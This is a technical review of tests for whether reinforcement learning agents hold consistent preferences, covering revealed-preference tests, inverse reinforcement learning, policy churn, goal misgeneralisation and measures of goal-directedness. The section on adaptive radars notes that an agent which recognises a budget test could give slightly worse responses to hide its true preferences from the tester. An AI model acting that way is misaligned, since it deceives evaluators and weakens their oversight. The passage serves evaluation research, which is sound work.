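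An agent can have stable preferences and still fail the linear test. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except taking the second action in both. Any such reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. This preference is consistent, but a linear test would reject it.

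Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds one reward expressing a task in several environments with the same states and actions, or shows that no such reward exists. Their method starts from a task that a designer specified, rather than from what an agent did, as the programme above does.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from behaviour that it assumes is optimal or nearly so, but far too many rewards fit. Researchers in this field call the rewards that satisfy conditions (1) and (2) for one environment the feasible reward set. A consistency test instead uses this set to check whether any non-trivial reward remains after the agent has acted in several environments.

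Kim and colleagues show that the set cannot grow as they add demonstrations, just as a CCEI cannot rise as the tester adds choices. Their demonstrations come from different agents in one environment, but the argument also holds for one agent in different environments, because each environment adds conditions on the same reward.

Theorists studied multiple environments mainly to identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, when two environments differ in suitable ways, either no reward fits the behaviour in both, or the reward is fixed up to an added constant. This result applies to agents trained with a reward bonus for randomness, so their action probabilities carry more information than a single best action would. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the requirement on the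 environments into a condition that is easy to check when there are few enough states to list.

A consistency test has power because an agent's choices might fit no reward, though this possibility is a nuisance for someone trying to recover the reward. Environments that identify the reward precisely are also likely to help detect an agent without a stable one.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider how to choose the environments. If the experimenter can set the transitions freely, a small number of experiments is enough to learn everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal. If the experimenter has only a fixed set of environments, choosing the one that adds the most information at each step is close to the best strategy. A tester with a maze generator is somewhere between these cases.

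### Adaptive radars

Engineers have run Afriat's test on simulations of the radar described earlier, which adjusts itself while tracking a drone. In the first simulation by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, each of the drone's 50 random manoeuvres set two prices, and the radar maximised the product of two measures of its accuracy. Its responses passed the test, as did those of a radar with a curved budget. A radar that responded at random failed with high probability.

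The drone may not be able to measure the radar's responses exactly, so a true maximiser could appear to violate GARP. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add an allowance Φ to the Afriat inequalities:

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ(aᵢⱼ + Φ)

They find the smallest allowance, Φ, that makes the inequalities solvable. For the inconsistent maze agent, both off-diagonal entries are −1, so this allowance is one step.

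The observer then simulates the measurement errors many times, each time recording M, the most that the errors could have distorted any comparison. If the radar is a maximiser, an allowance of M is always enough, so the smallest Φ can't exceed M. The observer rejects maximisation when the simulated M reaches Φ in less than, say, 5 per cent of cases. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that this procedure rejects a true maximiser at most 5 per cent of the time.

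They tried it on a radar dividing its time among three targets over 20 periods. With small errors the test easily distinguished a maximiser from a radar that divided its time at random, but with large errors the random radar often passed too. The observer can make this less likely by choosing better prices. Their algorithm nudges all the prices up or down at random, estimates how often random radars would pass in each case, and moves towards the prices at which fewer pass. In their simulations this substantially reduced the number of random radars that passed. A tester could search for corridor lengths in the same way.

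These experiments show that the test works on machines with known utility functions. The radars were programmed to maximise utility or to act at random, and none had learned its behaviour. The noise also differs from that in the maze test, where any randomness comes from the agent's own choice of actions.

A radar's designers may not want an observer to learn its utility function. Krishnamurthy describes how to program a radar to give slightly worse responses that only just satisfy the Afriat inequalities. This small loss of performance can make the true utility function much harder to identify. An agent that could recognise a budget test and had a reason to conceal its preferences could similarly mislead a tester who constructed a utility function from its choices.

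The single-agent test does not suit agents that share an environment, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy, 2015) uses a version of the test for games in which one shared function captures every player's incentive to change its action. This version covers only these games because almost any behavior would pass a test for equilibrium in games generally.

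### Simulated households

Economists have also trained reinforcement learning agents to act as consumers. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated household to choose how much to consume, save and work each quarter. The household was rewarded according to an ordinary economic utility function and had no other information about the economy. The training method, soft actor-critic, adjusts a policy using learned value estimates.

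After every 10,000 training steps, the experimenters froze the weights and ran ten test episodes from random starting states. They measured how far the household's choices were from satisfying each equation that economic theory gives for an optimal household, instead of using GARP. For example, an optimal household cannot gain by moving a little consumption from this quarter to the next.

The household reached the optimum after about 750,000 training steps and then drifted away from it. In a run of 10 million steps, it circled the optimum in long cycles. It stayed at the optimum only when the experimenters added a rule that held its actions there once they came close enough. In another experiment with ten random seeds, some households learned much more slowly than others, even when they started no further from the optimum.

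A tester who freezes only the final version of an agent could miss a better one from earlier in training. Saving the agent at regular intervals and running the same budgets on each version would show whether its consistency rises and falls with its return.

The household's score has two limitations that GARP avoids. The score requires the experimenter to know the utility function, so an agent that wanted only crosses would do badly on a similar score for the maze, despite its CCEI of 1. The equations also cover only small changes. The simulated economy has two steady states that satisfy them, one with high inflation and one with low. When Chen, Cont and colleagues let the household explore a region containing both, it settled in the high-inflation state, although the low-inflation state would have given it more utility.

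## Should value-based and policy-gradient agents score differently?

A policy-gradient agent samples its actions, so if a tester records one choice per budget, the agent will probably score lower than a value-based agent with the same preferences. The tester can remove that difference by changing how the agents select actions. There is no strong theoretical reason to expect any other difference.

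Nobody seems to have tested both DQN and PPO agents for GARP violations and compared the results. The closest studies each cover one algorithm. Brown and Young examined PPO agents' choices between pairs of objects. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) measured how much value a DQN agent's actions lose compared with the best ones. This section therefore relies on what each algorithm computes and on experiments designed for other purposes.

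### Choices within one state

In each state, a value-based agent computes one number for each action. Suppose the numbers are 0.5 for left, 0.3 for up and 0.1 for right. If the tester forbids some actions and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest number, it will go left whenever left is allowed, and up only when left is forbidden. It can't choose left over up on one menu and up over left on another, so it satisfies WARP for any set of numbers without ties.

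A policy-gradient agent also computes a score for each action, which engineers call a logit. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action a = e^(score of a) ÷ the sum of e^(score of b) over all permitted actions b

Engineers forbid an action by replacing its score with a very large negative number, as *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) explains. The action's probability falls to practically zero, and the probabilities of the other actions grow in proportion. If actions A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent takes A about 51 per cent of the time and B about 31 per cent. Forbidding C raises these figures to about 62 and 38 per cent, but A is still about 1.65 times as likely as B.

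Duncan Luce's choice axiom, from the 1950s, requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that the axiom is a probabilistic version of WARP. A chooser satisfies it if and only if the options it sometimes picks from each menu satisfy WARP and their relative probabilities stay the same when the menu shrinks. Softmax gives every permitted action some probability, so it meets the WARP condition trivially.

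These guarantees hold for any numbers, including those from an untrained network with random weights. So a test that only forbids actions within a single state gives no evidence of what an agent has learned.

Exploration noise can break Luce's rule even within one state. DQN agents usually explore by taking a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise take the action they value most. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent values A above B and B above C. When only B and C are available, it takes B 95 per cent of the time, so the odds are 19 to 1. When A is also available, the agent takes B or C only when exploring, so the odds between them are even. The agent's values are the same in both cases, so the tester should switch exploration off before testing.

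In a budget experiment, the agent sees each budget as a new image and scores the options separately for each one, so an agent without exploration noise can be inconsistent only if its scores for different images conflict. The image also shows the menu, so seeing C can change the scores for A and B.

### Errors that repeat

A value estimate is the true value plus an error. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that these errors can change the agent's choice even if they average to zero. This happens when the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the next best, is small.

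Action gaps in a maze can be small. With Brown and Young's rewards and no discounting, walking into a wall wastes only one move, so the gap between a good move and a bump is 0.1. If the errors in the agent's estimates of the two actions' values are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent will rank the bump higher in 24 per cent of such states. With a gap of 0.5, it would do so in about one state in 5,000.

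If a frozen value-based agent with no memory walks into a wall, it sees the same image, makes the same move, and stays there until the episode ends. Repeating the budget gives the same result every time, so the tester can't tell from repetition whether the choice was a preference or an accident. The tester can instead present the same budget in different ways, for example by mirroring the maze or bending the corridors without changing their length, and check whether the agent still chooses the same bundle.

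PPO agents make similar errors, because their scores also come from a network that generalises between images. In both kinds of agent, training does little to correct the ranking of actions that the agent rarely takes. If A was always available during training and the agent always took it, the order of B and C never affected the return. When a tester removes A, the agent chooses between B and C using scores that training hardly corrected.

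One error seems specific to value-based agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe a "self-reinforcing trap" that begins when an action earns a reward. The network raises its estimate for that action in the current state, and also in the next state if the two look alike. The update for the first estimate uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is now likely to be for the same action, so both keep rising. If the agent keeps relearning from the same step, the estimate can approach

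reward ÷ (1 − γ)

which is 10 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. They observed the expected pattern in the Atari game *Alien*, where the best-looking next action matched the previous one unusually often.

An agent with this fault might favour whichever object lay in the direction that had been rewarded most often. Mirroring the maze would expose this. The fault requires a next state, so it could arise in the budget maze, where play continues after each object, but not in mazes where reaching the object ends the episode.

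### Policy churn

The agent's choices can also depend on when the tester freezes it. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a value-based agent's highest-valued action changes during training on Atari games. In a typical DQN run, it changed in about 10 per cent of states after a single update. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Over a run of ten million updates, the highest-valued action changes about a million times in the average state.

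Churn continued at about 5 per cent of states per update even after the agent's performance had stopped changing. Most changes were between non-equivalent actions. A training method that widens action gaps reduced churn substantially, which fits the explanation that small errors cause it. Holding constant the training data or the network's prediction targets made little difference, but churn fell sharply when the experimenters trained only a linear function instead of a deep network. Schaul and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause is noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state.

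If the tester had frozen the agent one update later, its top-ranked move could therefore have differed in one state out of twenty. Far fewer of its bundles would change, because many routes lead to the same object. Going up then left, for example, often ends in the same place as going left then up. No one has measured how much churn affects which objects an agent collects, but a tester could do so by running the same budgets on several versions saved late in training. Each version needs its own CCEI, because pooling their choices would count a change between versions as an inconsistency within one agent.

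Schaul and colleagues suggested that churn might be much lower in agents that learn a policy directly, but their preliminary result hinted that some of these agents also have high churn. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found clear churn in PPO. PPO limits policy changes only in the states in the current batch of experience, so the policy can drift further in other states. Their results can't show which algorithm churns more, because they tested the value-based agent on small Atari-like games and PPO on simulated robots.

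They also found that penalising churn during training usually raised the return. Schaul and colleagues had found that agents sometimes did worse when they acted on an older, more stable copy of the network, apparently because churn helps them explore. These findings are compatible because penalising churn changed how the network learned, while Schaul's experiment changed which copy of it chose the actions. An agent's return is therefore a poor guide to how stable its choices are.

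Churn may be worse in agents trained on several tasks one after another. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that churn increases as a network loses its ability to adapt.

### Cycles from a perfectly ordered agent

Suppose a policy-gradient agent scores three objects at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the scores never change. The tester offers each pair once and records what the agent takes. By the softmax formula, it takes A over B with probability 0.622, B over C with probability 0.622 and A over C with probability 0.731. Its choices can form a cycle in two ways:

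- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.622 × 0.622 × 0.269 = 0.104
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.378 × 0.378 × 0.731 = 0.104

The agent therefore produces a cycle about 21 per cent of the time. An agent that flips a coin for each pair would produce one 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses the same count as its benchmark for chance. Observing a single choice per pair can therefore hardly distinguish an agent with a perfect ordering from one with no ordering.

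The cycle rate depends on how decisive the agent is. With scores of 4, 2 and 0 the order is the same, but the rate falls to about 3 per cent. Engineers often make policy-gradient agents less decisive on purpose, by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective, which rewards them for varied actions. For a single choice with a bonus of weight τ, the best policy is a softmax in which an option worth q has a score of q/τ. If the options are worth 0.5 and 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the optimal agent takes the better one only 88 per cent of the time. The training objective rewards this randomness, but a GARP test on single choices would count it as inconsistency.

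Sampling also matters more when a choice takes many steps. If an agent is trying to collect one cross and six rings and picks the intended object 95 per cent of the time, it gets all seven right only 70 per cent of the time, although it may be able to correct an early mistake later.

For any fixed scores, the two kinds of cycle are equally likely, as in the calculation above. If an agent's cycles run mostly in one direction, sampling from fixed scores can't explain the imbalance, and the tester should look for something in the images that changes the scores.

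### Recovering the order

The simplest remedy is to offer each pair many times and go by the majority, as in the monkey experiment.

| Times the tester offers each pair | Cycle rate with scores 1, 0.5 and 0 | Cycle rate with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 25% |
| 9 | 9% | 25% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 25% |

This assumes the runs are independent and the policy stays the same. For budgets, the equivalent is to record the bundle the agent collects most often. But a large budget contains dozens of bundles, and a very random agent may need thousands of runs before one is clearly the most frequent.

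The tester can also make the agent take its most likely action every time. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) mentions both this method and sampling as ways to choose actions from the same probabilities. Always taking the most likely action requires only one run, but it assumes that the most likely moves lead to the object the agent is most likely to reach. Suppose an agent at a junction goes left with probability 0.4, towards a ring, and up or right with probability 0.3 each, both towards a cross. It reaches the cross 60 per cent of the time when it samples, but always goes to the ring when it takes its most likely move. An agent that always takes its most likely move can also get stuck against a wall, as a value-based agent can.

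A third remedy is to read the probabilities directly from the network, which avoids sampling error. The network gives probabilities for moves, so the tester has to combine them along every route to find the probability of reaching each object. This is easy in a small maze but may be impractical in a large environment.

The tester then needs a standard for judging probabilities. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* applied two standards to monkeys. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, then A beats C more than half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C by a bigger margin than A beats B or B beats C. Luce's rule is stricter still because it requires the odds to multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1. Brown and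 Young used this rule for pairs in their mazes. Rawat notes that the usual method of training language models on human ratings builds Luce's rule into its reward model, although the rule is stricter than GARP.

A random-utility test asks whether the agent could be drawing one complete ranking at random each time and then following it. For up to five options, the probabilities for pairs pass if and only if every three options satisfy

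P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

as *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* explains. The condition is necessary because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If A is above B in 90 per cent of the rankings and B is above C in 90 per cent, both must hold in at least 80 per cent, so A must beat C at least 80 per cent of the time.

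The standards can disagree.

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Weak | Strong | Luce's rule | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.62, 0.73 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The middle two rows come from *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026). A single chooser who finds A and C hard to compare could produce 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would produce the cycle in the third row. Agents pooled from different training runs could produce the same cycle.

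A random-utility test is therefore a poor choice for a single agent. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, give the example of a politician who speaks as a firm republican or an astute socialist with equal probability each time. A random-utility test accepts this, although most people would call the politician inconsistent. In data on 26 people, Ok and Tserenjigmid found four whose choices fitted random utility but violated weak stochastic transitivity. Kitamura and Stoye (2018) provide a random-utility test for budgets, but it is NP-hard to compute.

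Ok and Tserenjigmid instead count an option as chosen if its probability is at least some fraction λ of the highest probability on the menu. They check whether the resulting choices fit a stable preference for every λ above 0 and up to 1. At λ = 1, only the most likely options count. An agent that follows Luce's rule passes at every λ, but so does one that picks uniformly at random, since the method treats it as indifferent between all the options. A tester who reads probabilities directly therefore has to report how far they are from uniform.

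Frequencies from a limited number of runs also contain sampling error. If the agent takes A over C in 48 runs out of 100, the true probability could easily be above half. Si provides a statistical test that allows for this, and warns that the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data, can give wrong results here. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for inventing its own index of intransitivity, and reclassify its participants using weak stochastic transitivity and random utility.

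### A head-to-head experiment

A fair comparison has to separate what an agent learned from how it selects actions. The tester could train at least ten DQN and ten PPO agents in the same budget mazes, with similar networks, and compare versions that earn about the same return. Each agent would face the same budgets twice, once taking its highest-scoring action and once sampling. For DQN, the tester would sample from a softmax over the value estimates, scaled so that its actions are about as random as PPO's.

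The arguments above lead to four predictions.

1. With one run per budget, both kinds of agent score lower when they sample, and this difference is larger than any difference between DQN and PPO when both take their highest-scoring actions. A large gap between the algorithms in that condition would mean that the training method matters after all.
2. As the tester adds runs, the most frequent bundles of a sampling agent become more consistent. If the violations remain after hundreds of runs, they come from the agent's scores and not from sampling.
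3. A DQN agent's violations occur mostly on budgets where its two best estimates are close at the moment it chooses an object. If they are just as common where the gap is wide, near-ties are not the main cause.
4. DQN agents change their bundles more often than PPO agents between versions saved late in training. The evidence for this one is weak, because churn also occurs in PPO and nobody has measured both on the same task.

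Mazes unlike those in training should lower both scores, but nothing in either algorithm indicates which would fall further.

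## What have existing tests of trained agents found?

No one appears to have published GARP or CCEI scores for a conventional reinforcement learning agent, meaning one trained on rewards in a game or simulator instead of on human text. Qian and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first mathematical framework for measuring the rationality of such agents, and the earlier work they review includes no revealed preference test. Other researchers have asked related questions, such as whether an agent pursues the goal its designer intended, or how well some utility function predicts its actions.

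### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in 2022. They trained agents on a platform game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding monsters. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, and the agents kept collecting them in levels that had far more keys than chests.

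A fall in return can mean that an agent has lost its skills or that it is using them for something else. These experiments could tell the two apart because the agents stayed visibly competent. But the experiments reveal little about consistency. With only two outcomes, the coin and the end of the level, an agent's preferences can't form a cycle. A habit of running right would also explain the behaviour just as well as a preference for the end of the level.

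### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young gave their maze agents many more chances to be inconsistent. They trained 12 agents, each on a different object, using three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which produced 96 more agents, and trained another 190 with a worthless distractor object in the maze. The test added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs.

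For each agent, they summarised the choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Every object gets one number, and

probability of reaching A before B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object. This is Luce's rule in different units, so the scores can't represent a cycle. Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three of them, and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in each pair of the fourth. They repeated this until they had held out each group once.

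The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, and the predicted frequencies were off by about 9 percentage points on average. If an agent's preference in each pair were unrelated to its preferences in the others, the scores would have been right only about half the time. This is the best evidence so far that agents trained by reinforcement learning can have fairly consistent preferences over outcomes they never had to compare in training.

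It is still hard to say how many cycles there were. Suppose an agent ranks all the objects consistently but chooses against that ranking in a random tenth of the pairs. Elo scores would predict close to 90 per cent of its choices, yet about 9 per cent of its 2,024 sets of three objects would form cycles, compared with 25 per cent if it chose at random. Elo scores could be just as accurate for an agent with no cycles if chance had distorted enough of the frequencies. Brown and Young have published their data, so someone could count the cycles directly.

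Brown and Young left out near-ties, the pairs in which the two frequencies differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is reasonable because there is little to predict, but agents are also most likely to be inconsistent on these pairs, so leaving them out raises the accuracy. Some near-ties still pass this cutoff by chance, which adds noise to the figure. An agent that likes two objects equally, and reaches one or the other in all 100 episodes, will show a gap of at least 10 points 37 per cent of the time. The noise is worse when many episodes end with neither object reached, and these agents typically ignored most objects.

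The objects also share colours and shapes, so the 276 pairs provide far fewer than 276 independent chances to be inconsistent. For example, an agent that heads for any cross and is indifferent to everything else has a clear preference in only 80 of the pairs, and Elo scores would predict nearly all of those. Brown and Young measured a prediction error of 0.368 for a uniform guess, 0.092 for 24 separate object scores per agent, and 0.125 for only ten numbers per agent, one for each colour and one for each shape. The ten numbers therefore achieve 88 per cent of the improvement over a uniform guess that the 24 scores do.

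Such indifference is compatible with real preferences, since an agent with a goal such as "any cross" would make the same choices. But each choice was between two single objects, so the test can't show whether an agent would trade rings for crosses at a stable rate, such as three to one. Because the mazes were random, an agent that always walked to the nearer object would also look indifferent.

### Where the preferences came from

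The shape of the training object usually influenced an agent's later choices more than the object's colour did. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds, and its preference for diamonds was only weak. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Agents trained in two stages often kept goals from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses did. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses preferred crosses much less strongly than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

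Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model of learning. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training on an object raises both until the total reaches a target. If the target is 1 and both features learn at the same speed, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamonds only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
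| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the agent has only half as much left to learn. The learning curves support this. Return often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some agents it didn't fall, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

In the fitted model, features gain value at different speeds. Training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the added value on the shape, while training on a red diamond puts slightly more than half on the colour. The model predicts the preferred object in 79 per cent of pairs from an agent's training history alone. A version that ignores the first stage is right in 72 per cent.

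A tester who offers the agent only objects from the latest stage of training could therefore miss a goal the agent learned earlier. These results come from one network design, with one random seed per agent, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with a value-based agent.

### How well a utility function predicts actions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

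The prediction has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. For each level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. These policies have a softmax form, and a number β sets how strongly they favour better actions. If π_β is the policy for a given β and n is the number of available actions, then

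MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the expected sum over decisions of [log π_β(action taken) − log(1/n)]

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is also 80 per cent, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

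Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and an agent that acts at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such agents a negative score if this seems wrong.

When the tester doesn't know the agent's goal, a program can search a family of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They represented the utility functions with a small neural network that assigned a value to each state.

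| Policy | MEG for the designer's reward | Best MEG found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal covers one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal covers four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random action 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random action 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random action 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random action 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Enlarging the goal halved the score for the designer's reward, although both policies were optimal. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The search's score did not fall, because it found a narrower goal, the nearest of the four squares, which was where the agent actually went. The power of a GARP test similarly affects how much passing it shows about the agent, but the tester has to calculate power separately.

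In the first row, the search found a lower score than the designer's reward gives. The network should be able to represent that reward closely, so the search probably missed the best function. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent has no goal or that the search failed to find it.

Even a few random actions greatly reduced the score for the designer's reward. A likely reason is that the softmax policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas an agent that sometimes acts at random is as likely to step towards the cliff as to waste a move. Exploration noise could have the same effect on a DQN agent, so a tester should switch it off here too.

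The result depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function can refer to. If the function can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score. MEG also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. An agent that collects a key to reach a coin may therefore seem to want the key.

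The score also covers only the situations the agent reaches. Two nearly identical agents that make different first moves could end up in different parts of the maze and get very different scores.

### Random rewards against random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a utility function by considering a very large number of reward functions. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One draws a random reward function and takes an optimal policy for it, and the other picks an action at random for each state. The goal-directedness of a policy is

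G = probability of getting it from a random reward ÷ probability of getting it from random actions

In a simple example with two rooms, an agent can stay where it is or move to the other room, and each room has a random reward for every step spent there. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there, so there are two possible best policies, one for each room. Each is best for half of the reward functions but makes up only a quarter of random policies, so each has G = 2. An agent that always changes rooms or always stays where it is has G = 0.

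Larger environments have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to guess which of the two methods produced a policy. If both methods generate the same number of policies and the classifier's estimate is accurate, G equals p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the policy came from a reward. They also tried sparse rewards, which are simpler goals because they are close to zero in most places.

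In random environments with ten states and four actions, the classifiers' most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often. The classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards.

Xu and Rivera trained 50 agents on sparse rewards and 50 on ordinary random rewards in Taxi, a game with 500 states in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger. Classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But when Xu and Rivera took agents trained on the normal Taxi reward and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the agents got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings hardly changed. They then replaced every action in these policies with its partner, swapping north with south and east with west, and the ratings still didn't change. The classifiers seem to have learned how often an agent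 stays put rather than whether it makes progress.

The failure concerns the classifier more than the definition, but the definition is also flawed because it favours policies that are optimal for many reward functions. An agent with a firm but unusual goal, whose policy is optimal for very few reward functions, would get a low score.

### Value lost to worse actions

Qian and colleagues compare each action with the best one available. If Q(s, a) is the return the agent would get by taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards, the loss at one step is

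Q(s, best action) − Q(s, action taken)

and the rational value risk is the expected total loss over an episode. Bumping into a wall in Brown and Young's maze, for example, would add 0.1.

The rational value risk turns out to be a measure of return. Write V(s) for the best possible return from state s, so that each loss is V(s) − Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is the reward for this step plus the expected V of the next state. When the losses are added up, V for every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves

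rational value risk = best possible expected return − the agent's expected return

An agent that reliably pursues something the designer did not reward will therefore look irrational, however consistent its choices are.

The experiments measure a different quantity, the gap between the risk after training and an average of the same losses during training. Qian and colleagues trained DQN agents in Taxi and in Cliff Walking, a game similar to CliffWorld. During training, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. They then tested the agent without these replacements. The gap grew as the replacements became more frequent.

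They also tried to reduce the gap by penalising large weights during training. With replacements in 10 per cent of steps, the best penalty reduced the average gap over five runs from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. However, two of the five penalty strengths made almost no difference in Cliff Walking, and the gap for unpenalised agents in Taxi had a standard deviation of 22.9. A small gap doesn't mean that an agent chooses well, since an agent that wasted as much value in testing as in training would have no gap.

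In most environments no one knows the true values, so Qian and colleagues propose using the agent's own estimates. A DQN agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value would then have no measured loss, even if its estimates were badly wrong. Their agents chose actions by softmax, so their measured loss isn't automatically zero, but it partly reflects how randomly they choose.

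### Unused ability

An agent may fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by estimating what a model could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

score = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return with full use of its abilities − random return)

One study had language models build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only with some error. It tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block, then calculated how tall a tower that accuracy should allow. Most models scored below 1, meaning their towers were shorter than predicted, and they took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models,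 but the method would suit maze agents. A tester could measure how well an agent walks down a corridor to a single object, calculate the return it could earn when there are two, and compare that with the return it actually earns. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model with a low score may be pursuing a goal of its own, such as giving short answers.

### The same three agents under each measure

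The three agents from the two-budget example show how far these measures can disagree. Each agent had 8 steps in each maze and picked one of the five bundles that used all 8. The table below treats each pick as a single decision and assumes the agents can walk the corridors perfectly. The MEG calculation allows any utility function that increases with both quantities, as GARP does, and requires β to be positive. The random-reward ratio uses rewards for a cross and a ring drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

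| Agent | CCEI | MEG per maze | Random-reward ratio | Value lost per maze | Capability-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inconsistent | 0.875 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Crosses only | 1 | 1.61 | 9.4 | 1.04 | −1.15 |

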